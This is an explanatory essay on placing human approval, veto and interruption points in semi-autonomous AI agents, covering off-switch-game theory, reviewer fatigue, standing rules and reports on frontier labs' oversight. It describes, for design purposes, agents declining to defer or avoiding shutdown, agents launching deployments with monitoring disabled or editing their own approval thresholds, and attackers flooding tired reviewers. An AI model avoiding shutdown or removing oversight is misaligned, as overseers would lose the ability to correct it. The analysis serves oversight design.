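# Human approval and veto points for semi-autonomous agents: where to place them and who should hold them

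## Approval points, veto points and the people who hold them

A semi-autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions itself but must stop, or can be stopped by a person, at defined points. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build AI agents, reports that most agents in production have points where a human operator can inspect a proposed action, approve it, reject it or redirect the work. The person or body with that power at a given point is its holder.

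Organisations use approval and veto points because an agent saves little labour if a person checks every step, and its mistakes take effect at once if nobody checks anything. A designer therefore has to decide which actions stop for a person's decision and who makes that decision.

A hypothetical association has 4,000 members, an online forum and a hardship fund. Its agent removes posts, suspends accounts, pays hardship grants of up to €1,000 and drafts changes to the association's rules. Three parties might hold the power to approve or veto these actions: a dozen volunteer moderators, an outside lawyer acting as legal observer, and an elected committee of seven.

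### How the agent runs

The agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies instructions, a memory and tools. A tool is any connection that lets the agent read or change another system, such as the forum's delete function or access to the association's bank account. Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's work as a repeating cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. From the outside, each cycle starts with a goal, followed by a plan, a proposed action, its execution and a result.

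Suppose a member asks for €400 towards overdue rent. The committee has set the agent the goal of handling applications under the fund's rules. The agent reads the application and plans to check membership, look for earlier grants, pay, and write to the applicant. When it reaches the payment, the model produces a line of structured text that names a tool and its inputs (pay, €400, this account). The model cannot make the payment itself. The harness reads the line and either passes it to the bank or holds it. Once the bank has paid, its confirmation goes back to the model as new text, and the next pass begins.

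A person can stop a payment after the agent proposes it and before the system executes it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to build safeguards for higher-risk actions into the system rather than write them into the agent's instructions. A payment tool that will not run without a recorded approval still blocks an unapproved payment when the model fails to follow an instruction to ask first.

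People can also intervene elsewhere in the cycle, by narrowing the goal beforehand, editing the plan, stopping an action partway through or examining the result. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), intervening only at the start is not enough, because a consent screen shown before the work begins does not let anyone withdraw permission during the work or block a particular tool call.

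### Kinds of stop

At an approval point, an action does not happen until a person says yes. At a veto point, it goes ahead unless a person objects during the veto window, which is the time between the announcement and the execution. With an approval point, the rent grant would sit in a queue until somebody approved it. With a veto point, the agent could announce on Monday that it will pay on Wednesday, and do so if nobody has objected. A step labelled "request for approval" is still a veto point, with a two-day window, if two days of silence count as consent.

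In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software pauses the action for review, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes as the reviewer directs. People can later use the record to check, for example, who approved a payment and what information they were shown.

An interruption halts work that is already under way. The person who holds this power can act on anything that looks wrong, without waiting for a proposal. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) shows why approval beforehand cannot replace it, using 1,000 randomised trials of simulated robots under several systems of software checks. The systems that screened actions before execution did so about equally well. Only the one that also monitored execution detected any of the violations that arose at that stage, and it detected 61.3% of them. The checks in these trials were automatic, but human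 approval beforehand has the same limitation, because the approver can't take into account what changes during execution.

Review after the fact lets the reviewer reverse an action, compensate somebody or change the rules for next time. European platform law relies on it heavily. As Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, explains, the EU's Digital Services Act and its copyright directive let software make the first decision on a post, with qualified staff reviewing it only afterwards. This works for a deleted post, which a moderator can restore in seconds, but much less well for a grant to a fraudster, since the money has probably gone.

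A reserved decision is one that only humans may make, however capable the agent is. The association could let its agent draft rule changes but have only people decide whether to adopt them. In practice, a reserved decision can be hard to distinguish from an approval point. IMDA describes X0PA, a recruitment company whose agents score and rank candidates while recruiters do the shortlisting and make the final selection. Recruiters make a reserved decision if they weigh the candidates afresh, but if they simply take the top-ranked candidate, they are approving the agent's choice.

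Escalation means sending an action to a human instead of letting the agent proceed. A standing rule is an instruction, set in advance, that allows, blocks or escalates a whole class of actions. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, has both. It reads files without asking but asks before editing them, and an approval to edit lasts for that session. It also asks before running a command on the computer's operating system, and that approval can last for the whole project. An engineer who gives project-long approval is in effect setting a standing rule for actions that nobody has seen yet.

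### The four settings of a stop

Every approval or veto point has four settings: what triggers it, when it occurs, what happens if nobody responds, and who holds it. The association could choose these settings for its hardship grants in at least two ways.

| Setting | Grants with an approval point | Grants with a veto point |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any grant above €300 | Every grant |
| Moment | After the eligibility check, before payment | On announcement, 48 hours before payment |
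| Silence | No payment | Payment goes through |
| Holder | Two committee members, who must both agree | Any one committee member |

Each setting can be changed independently, and a small change in one can matter more than the rest of the design. If the committee does not meet in August, no one gets a large grant that month under the approval point, but under the veto point everyone the agent has selected gets one, including anyone it selected wrongly.

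Triggers for human review can be listed in advance or arise from events while the agent is running. IMDA's guidance lists high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that individual users set for themselves. *Agent-Native Applications* adds that the software coordinating the work can trigger a review when, for instance, costs accumulate.

IMDA recommends refusing by default when human supervisors can't be reached, and treats this as a response to a breakdown. At a veto point, however, silence is normal, and the design depends on treating it as consent.

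The last row of the table contains a name and a quorum, which is the number of holders who must agree before an approval or a veto takes effect. Requiring two people to approve a grant makes payment harder, but requiring two vetoes to block it makes payment easier.

### Two ways to be wrong

A holder can approve a harmful action or refuse an acceptable one. The second error is a false veto. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when needed. Their most demanding standard requires overseers to step in on faulty outputs while trusting sound ones, so that oversight also reduces the risks that human intervention itself introduces.

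Two rates describe how a holder performs:

- catch rate = harmful proposals refused ÷ all harmful proposals
- false-veto rate = acceptable proposals refused ÷ all acceptable proposals

Neither the catch rate nor the false-veto rate means much without the other. Both are 100% for a holder who refuses everything, zero for one who approves everything, and about 50% for one who tosses a coin. All three holders are as likely to approve a harmful proposal as an acceptable one, so their decisions don't show which proposals are harmful. The holder who approves everything without judging is a rubber stamp, the most common worry about human approval. A holder's decisions help separate harmful proposals from acceptable ones when the catch rate is clearly above the false-veto rate.

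When harmful proposals are rare, most vetoes will fall on acceptable ones unless the veto holder is very accurate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals in a month, 20 of them harmful, and the holder vetoes 80% of the harmful proposals and 5% of the acceptable ones. The holder stops 16 harmful actions and lets 4 through, but also refuses 49 of the 980 acceptable proposals. About three in four vetoes are therefore mistakes, even though the holder is a fairly good reviewer.

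Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. Restoring 49 wrongly delayed forum posts is a nuisance, but if 49 members wrongly miss their rent money, the 16 bad grants that the holder stopped would have to be costly ones to justify it.

### Levels, loops and roles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. Level five has an approval point, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. Level six has a veto point, where the computer selects an action and informs the human in time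 to stop it. The two levels differ only when the human does nothing, in which case the computer acts at level six but not at level five.

A single ladder of automation levels can't show that a machine does one part of a job alone but waits for a person at another. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each with its own level of automation. The association's agent might gather and analyse everything about a grant unaided but have no power to decide on it.

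Military writers speak of loops instead. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a human "in the loop" as directly involved in a process, a human "on the loop" as overseeing an otherwise automated process, and a human "off the loop" as absent from it. In 2012, Human Rights Watch gave "in the loop" a stricter sense, for weapons that "select targets and deliver force only with a human command", which is an approval point. "On the loop" is vaguer. It covers both a committee member with 48 hours to cancel a payment and a moderator who happens to be watching the log as posts disappear.

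The most widely used recent scheme sorts agents by what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, and give it the same research task at five levels of autonomy:

- As operator, the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
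- As consultant, the user gives advice and asks for changes but may have no way to take control.
- As approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle that it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
- As observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues use the comparison to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require even a very capable agent to ask for approval before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their five levels to rate the risk of an organisation's agents, and requires stricter controls as autonomy rises.

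The scheme leaves two gaps for the association. It gives an agent a single overall level of autonomy, but the association may want to be an observer of spam removal and an approver of grants. That is easy to arrange because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the harness can set autonomy separately for each task and tool. The second gap is harder to close. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may even be another AI agent. A member who asks for a grant is therefore the user, but no association would let applicants approve their own grants. The scheme sets how much control the user has, but it doesn't specify who should have that control when an agent acts for a group whose members want different things.

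### What the three holders see, and what they risk

Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must be able to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. The association can give someone control by changing a setting, but that person's understanding depends on what they can see, and their willingness to use the control depends partly on what they stand to lose.

The moderators see the forum, so they know the thread a post came from, the quarrel behind it and which members are joking. They do not see grant applications or the accounts. They are unpaid, so every proposal in their queue takes up part of their evening, and they risk their standing among people they know. When the agent suspends a popular member, the complaints go to the moderators first, even if none of them saw the case.

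The legal observer can read the rulebook, the agent's log and any file someone sends them about an action, but seldom looks at the forum and knows few of its members. As a lawyer, the observer risks their professional reputation, and possibly a negligence claim, if they let an unlawful suspension pass, but has almost nothing to lose from a mistaken veto.

The committee sees the budget, the grant applications and the formal complaints, but little of the daily conversation. Its members can lose their seats at the next election and, depending on the law, may have to answer personally for misspent money. They also have an interest in what the agent does, because some of the posts it proposes to remove will criticise the committee and some of the rule changes it drafts will concern elections.

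The member whose account or grant is at stake has no power to approve or veto the agent's actions, even though that member often knows the case better than any of the people who do and has the most to lose from a wrong decision.

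## Which actions should wait for a human

Every approval point takes someone's time and delays the agent. It is worth having if its refusals prevent more harm than the delays and mistaken refusals cause. That depends on the action and on how well the approver can tell good proposals from bad ones.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of a robot deciding whether to wait for a human before acting. The robot is considering a single action with a value U to the human, positive if it helps and negative if it does harm, but does not know U exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. Waiting is effectively an approval point, because the human then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

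If U is the value of an action, its expected value, E[U], is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Acting immediately yields E[U]. Waiting for a human who refuses every harmful action and no others yields E[max(U, 0)], because refusal replaces each negative value with zero. Waiting for a human who approves everything also yields E[U].

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is +4. A perfect reviewer would raise that to +9. In one experiment on human approval, the catch rate was only 13.6%. A reviewer with that rate would add about 0.7, and a few false vetoes would remove most of the gain.

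| Who decides | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone, or a rubber stamp | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4.00 |
| A perfect reviewer | 0.9 × 10 | 9.00 |
| Catch rate 13.6%, no false vetoes | 9 − 5 × 0.864 | 4.68 |
| Catch rate 13.6%, false-veto rate 5% | 9 × 0.95 − 5 × 0.864 | 4.23 |

The last reviewer improves on the unsupervised agent by 0.23 per action, not counting the attention that reviewing takes. The gain would disappear if the false-veto rate rose to 7.6%.

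The same arithmetic gives a general condition. Review pays when

catch rate × chance of harm × size of loss > false-veto rate × chance of benefit × size of gain + cost of attention.

With the weak reviewer in the last row, and ignoring attention, the condition holds only if the chance of harm is above about 7%. At a 1% chance of harm, the expected value is 9.40 with the agent alone and 8.97 with the reviewer. But if the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50, the same reviewer would be worth having even if only one action in 1,350 was harmful. A weak reviewer can therefore make results worse on routine actions and still be valuable on the few that could do great damage.

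### Whether the agent has a reason to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a robot would leave its off switch alone. In their model, the robot's only aim is to benefit the human, and it can learn about U from the human's decision. They prove that if the human decides perfectly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot believes U could be either positive or negative. In the example above, the robot gains 5 by waiting, which equals the expected harm the human prevents.

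An agent's incentive to wait for a human depends on its uncertainty about the action. If it is certain that an action is beneficial, it can't learn anything useful from a reviewer, and any chance of a mistaken refusal makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an agent will defer only to a human who never errs. Sometimes this is the right behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is certain and wrong has the same incentive to go ahead, and people need the veto most in that case.

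One reply is to build agents that remain uncertain about what people want. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting as

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × P.

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U and σ² is the variance of its belief, so a larger σ² means more doubt. S measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's true value, and P is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A reviewer who approves everything has an S of zero and never overrules a proposal that the robot favours, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. A reviewer who tosses a coin also has an S of zero but overrules the robot half the time, so the robot expects to lose half of |μ| by waiting. The reviewer's quality therefore affects both the agent's incentive to ask and the outcome once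 it asks.

However, the robot in the model is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a designer makes it more uncertain than that, it becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and allows any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the human's mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) retains the original concern that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

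Even a perfect reviewer may not be enough if the agent knows things that the reviewer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a robot and a human with different information, and shows that a robot assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less. The association is in a similar situation, since the agent may have read every application to the hardship fund while a committee member sees a few lines about one of them.

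The other response is to make the agent's incentives matter less, for example with a payment tool that requires a recorded approval. This works only if the agent has no other way to spend the money, so a designer who can't rely on the agent to ask for approval has to control its access.

### When both sides pay for asking

The off-switch game covers a single decision and assumes no penalty for using the human's attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to a long series of decisions and adds a penalty for each interruption. At every step, the agent chooses to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), while the human simultaneously chooses to be permissive ("trust") or check ("oversee"). The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposal goes ahead.

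Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by asking less cannot harm the human by doing so. First, whenever the agent or the human alone changes behaviour, that player's expected payoff must change by the same amount as a single quantity shared by both. Second, being asked more often must not in itself benefit the human.

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards. The result then follows immediately, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. But a cautious designer of a real agent would want to establish much of what this assumes. Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward at any step differs from a common reward by at most κ, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. Their first experiment uses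 γ = 0.99, which gives a bound of 400κ, so small disagreements could in principle add up to a large loss over a long task.

In that experiment, an agent learned a route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava on it in three places. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with a random safe move. Each step into lava carried a penalty of 50 for both players, while asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. As the two learned by trial and error, the rate of steps into lava fell from about 15% to zero, and their rate of intervention fell from about half the time to 28.2%.

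The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant follows vague instructions to operate email, payment services or a smart lock. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. But a language model played the human, and by design a risky step always ended safely if the agent asked and the "human" checked. The experiment shows that an agent can learn when to ask a reliable overseer, but it did not test what the agent would learn from an overseer who catches 13.6% of harmful proposals.

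### Sorting actions by what they can do

Designers of most agents decide in advance which actions need human approval, rather than having the agent learn when to ask. They usually sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement they call an approval gate. The software checks each action first against rules that forbid actions, then against rules that allow them, and sends any action that matches neither to a person. The forbidding rules come first so that, for example, permission to send email does not override a ban on sending out applicants' bank details.

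For the association, deleting an advertisement for fake watches is easy to undo and does little damage if wrong, so a standing rule can allow it. A €900 grant is hard to recover and large enough to matter, so it should wait for a person. A €30 grant is just as hard to recover, but the committee might accept an occasional mistake to save its members' time. Publishing somebody's hardship application does serious, irreversible damage, and the agent never has a good reason to do it, so a rule should forbid it.

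Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. A moderator can lift a suspension in seconds, but if the agent suspends a candidate two days before the committee elections, lifting the suspension a week later does not restore the lost campaign. A designer who labels every suspension "reversible" because the software has an undo button will miss such cases.

Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up. A hundred €30 grants to accounts that one fraudster controls cost €3,000, yet no single payment looks worth checking. Huang and Zhou recommend a separate set of nested limits for such cases, including caps on spending and on how often the agent can use a tool. With a monthly cap on automatic grants, the next small payment after the cap was reached would wait for a person.

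How finely to grade actions is a matter of judgement. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block too many safe actions, while very fine ones make the sorting system a burden to maintain.

### Scores, thresholds and a tiring reviewer

The software can give every action a risk score and escalate those above a threshold, instead of relying on fixed categories. The right threshold depends on how bad a needless escalation is compared with a missed one, and the two are seldom equal. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tests such a system on actions that a coding agent might take. The penalty for a safe action is 0 if it runs and 1 if it is escalated, for the annoyance. Letting an action run that needed approval carries a penalty of 5. For an action that should never happen, the penalty is 50 if it runs and 1 if it is escalated.

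These penalties determine how likely harm must be before escalation is worthwhile. If an action is either safe or catastrophic, escalating it carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, while letting it run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the chance of catastrophe, so anything above a 2% chance should go to a person. If the action is either safe or in need of approval, the break-even point is about 17%. The threshold therefore depends on penalties that somebody has to choose. Turan chose the ratio of 50 to 1 and notes that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

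Turan assembled 125 actions and labelled them himself: 42 safe, 52 needing approval and 31 to block. He deliberately included hard cases. More than 50 were ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 were disguised or hostile, such as a file-deletion command hidden in encoded text. Another 12 looked alarming but were harmless. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and Anthropic's Haiku language model scored the rest.

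The scores were a poor guide to these cases. To catch every dangerous action, the system had to escalate nearly every safe one too, and with Turan's costs the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything. Averaged over all possible thresholds, about 37% of the actions that the system let run were dangerous. Random scores would have given about 66%, the share of dangerous actions in the set. Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, reduced the figure only to 35%. Normal use would involve far more easy cases, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often such a system would fail there.

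Turan also questions whether "dangerous" has a single correct meaning. He had three AI personas label the same 125 actions, with one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. One persona called 87 of the actions safe, and another only 45. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually described as moderate. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement reflects the instructions, so the figure doesn't measure how far human reviewers would differ.

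People do agree well on the narrower question of what a tool does and affects. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three human annotators labeled 120 software tools by what they do, what sensitive data they handle, and whether they affect other people, money or the physical world. Agreement was 0.88 or 0.89 on each. The two results come from different materials and different kinds of reviewer, but they suggest that a committee will find a trigger such as "spends money" easier to apply than "too risky".

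The main result in *Oversight Has a Capacity* concerns what happens when the reviewer gets tired. Turan assumes that a reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action that comes up for review, follows the formula

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th action, stops 80% of dangerous actions by the 35th and 50% by the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. The system can now fail in two ways. If it escalates too little, dangerous actions run without review. If it escalates too much, harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive.

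| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case the safest rate is below 100%. Turan says this follows from the fatigue he assumed. He did not observe any tired reviewers, and he chose the slope of 0.02 and the floor of 0.2 himself. He also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, even overnight. An attacker could exploit fatigue by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests and hiding a harmful one among them.

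Two features of the model limit what a designer can conclude from it. The safest policy still sends 80 or 90 of the 125 actions to the reviewer, well beyond any of the capacities, because even a tired reviewer stops some dangerous actions and nothing stops those that run without review. So the model does not support escalating only a handful of actions when the scores are this poor. The result also depends on the reviewer seeing actions in the order they arrive. If the reviewer could start with the highest scores, adding low-scoring actions to the end of the queue would never make the earlier decisions worse, and escalating everything would again be safest. A committee that decides on grants once a week can sort its queue this way, but a moderator dealing with posts as they appear usually can't.

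### Rules that people set in advance

If repeated approval requests wear people out, one remedy is to let them decide once by setting a standing rule. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and follow-up tasks. Eleven were necessary for the work the user had requested. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond that work, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

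One group of 34 approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 saw only the ten actions that a language model had escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group, of 35, first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

The people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, those with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The standing-rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the language model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

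Participants let through far more overreach by approving requests than through the rules they set. They chose "ask", which postpones the decision, for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "allow" rules let 15 through automatically and "never" rules stopped 31. The other 199 came back to participants as requests for approval, and they wrongly approved 133 of them.

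Participants with standing rules also made worse decisions about the requests they did see. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who reviewed every action. Had they also approved 40%, about 39% of all overreach would have gone through, nearly the same as with no rules. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests from it, which may have removed some of the more cautious decisions from the 67%. But that can't explain why this group let more overreach through overall. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the dangerous cases when they set their rules. Yan did not test this or any other explanation.

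Both actions that read private data were overreach, so choosing "never" for private information would have blocked them without affecting any necessary work. Participants could not know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved reading bank transactions 15 times and private messages 17 times.

The group that reviewed every action also provides rare figures for both kinds of error. If overreach counts as harm, these participants caught 59.6% of harmful actions and vetoed 5.9% of necessary ones. A reviewer with these rates would raise the expected value in this section's opening example from 4 to about 6.45, before accounting for the attention that review takes. The participants spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

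Yan's results don't support the idea that people are more careful when they get fewer requests. When the language model selected the requests, it cut them from 18 to 10 without missing any overreach, but participants approved slightly more of the overreach than those who saw all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't contradict Turan's model either. The study was also limited because no real money or messages were at stake, the four categories were broad, and Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points.

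Standing rules also need software to identify which rule applies. Yan built a version in which a language model reads each tool's name and description and assigns the tool to categories. In a simulation of "never" rules, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When doubtful cases were sent to a person, the share it wrongly let through fell to 11%, but the share of allowable tools that were blocked or unnecessarily sent to a person was 7%.

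The association's committee could avoid part of this problem by writing narrower rules. The rule "ask about grants" leaves every grant to be decided later. "Pay up to €100 to a member of at least a year's standing who has had no grant in the past six months" settles many cases in advance, and "never pay into an account that another applicant has used" settles some of the worst ones. Yan suggests that the software could propose such rules by finding patterns in past approvals and, before people choose an "ask" rule, could show them which actions it would send back to them.

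### Decisions that stay with people

Scores and standing rules can change as an agent improves. Many developers favour graduated autonomy, in which the number of approval points depends on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and falls as the agent proves reliable. This uses people's time well where mistakes are common enough to show up in the record, but it works less well for rare disasters. Even if an agent has paid 300 grants in a row without error, its true error rate could be close to 1%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of such a run. In the earlier example with a possible loss of 5,000, even a weak reviewer was worth having at an error rate of one in 1,350. To rule out a rate that high with the same confidence, the agent would need more than 4,000 faultless actions.

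A reserved decision goes to a human regardless of the agent's record. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes requiring highly capable AI systems to ask a human before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "OK", and the system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman is concerned about a future in which AI systems do what people intend but run companies, and perhaps governments, much faster than people can.

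Schulman calls the idea "deeply flawed" and raises the main objections himself. It slows everything down, so there would be constant pressure to abandon it. He thinks a more serious problem is that regulators would be pressured to reserve decisions that AI systems ought to be able to make. He compares this with the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A list of reserved decisions can protect jobs or the authority of the people who wrote it as easily as it protects the public. His proposal also has the AI system enforce the limit on itself, so it depends on the system's willingness to ask, which the off-switch game shows to be fragile.

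AI companies already face this question in practice, because their agents do a growing share of the work of building new AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that people still make the major decisions about whether to go ahead, although other work is passing to agents quickly. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development led by its model Claude, with humans supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People at the leading companies review less than 0.01% of what the agents do.

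Pistillo and colleagues want each company to disclose which decisions it will reserve for humans, however capable its agents become. Companies could disclose this confidentially to the government, in published reports, or both. The candidの decisions include starting an expensive training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, pausing development because of a risk, and weakening the oversight of agents. They found no clear commitment of this kind. Anthropic, for example, has said that it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. They also want companies to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway, and to plant flawed proposals to test how often the humans overrule them.

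Human approval is especially important for decisions to weaken oversight, because an agent that can make them can remove every other approval point. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring".

An agent told only to finish a job hasn't been told which safeguards it may remove along the way, and if it reads the instruction broadly, it will see no need to ask. The association has the same weakness if its agent can edit the €300 threshold above which grants need approval. Storing the threshold where only the committee's own accounts can change it protects it better than telling the agent to leave it alone.

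## Where in the agent's work the stop should fall

Once the committee has decided that an action needs a person's judgement, it must choose when that person sees it. Suppose the association's agent handles 40 hardship applications in one batch. The committee could approve a budget before the agent opens any applications, the agent's plan for ranking them, each payment in turn, or the finished list of payments before it goes to the bank. Or a committee member could watch the payments go out and stop the run if something looks wrong.

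| Position | What the reviewer can know | What the reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate or budget | The goal and the limits, but none of the agent's choices | Everything |
| Plan | The intended steps, but not how the agent will carry them out | Everything, at the price of some planning time |
| Each action | The exact next step, but little of what it belongs to | That step and later ones |
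| Finished work, before it takes effect | The whole result, but not always how the agent reached it | Every outside effect, at the price of all the work |
| Interruption at will | Whatever has happened so far, if someone is watching | Only what has not happened yet |

In principle, the best time for approval is when the work is finished but before it takes effect, because the reviewer sees the most and can still prevent all the harm. This works only if every outside effect passes through one place where it can be stopped. If the agent writes to applicants as it goes along, for example, some effects will have happened before the work is finished. A long piece of work also takes a long time to check. Approving each action is easier each time, but the reviewer can miss harm that builds up over several steps.

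### Plans and permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop for human approval at two of these positions. It can present a plan before it starts, and in manual mode it asks permission for individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests.

Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve permission requests by reflex. That may be right, but the two rates don't establish it. Nobody has sorted these plans and commands into good and bad, so neither rate measures how often users catch the bad ones. Anthropic also notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so someone who refuses 3% of them could be refusing the right ones. The 13.6% catch rate in the previous section is better evidence of careless approval, because it comes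 from an experiment in which Anthropic showed 1,053 testers a command it knew to be dangerous.

Plans may simply need more correction. A plan contains many choices, and a user who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan. If a plan contained 16 independent choices, and users objected to each 3% of the time, the rate at which they refuse permission requests, they would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Many rejections are probably about preference, such as wanting a different software library, rather than safety. People who ask for a plan also presumably intend to read it.

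The figures show that reviewing a plan often changes the work, while reviewing a single command seldom does. So a committee that wants to influence how its agent ranks the 40 applicants should ask to see the ranking method first, when changing it takes almost no work.

Reviewing an agent's plan can't catch the mistakes the agent makes in carrying it out. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected 9 July. The plan would have shown the correct date, so a reviewer would have approved it.

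Requiring approval for every action would in principle catch such errors, but many Claude Code users remove those stops. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

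In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checking the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. A classifier, software that sorts actions into safe and risky, now checks each action in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, engineers who use this mode review finished pull requests, which are proposed code changes that take effect only when someone merges them, instead of reviewing each step. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

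### Watching instead of approving

People who stop approving each action can still interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users of Claude Code change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted.

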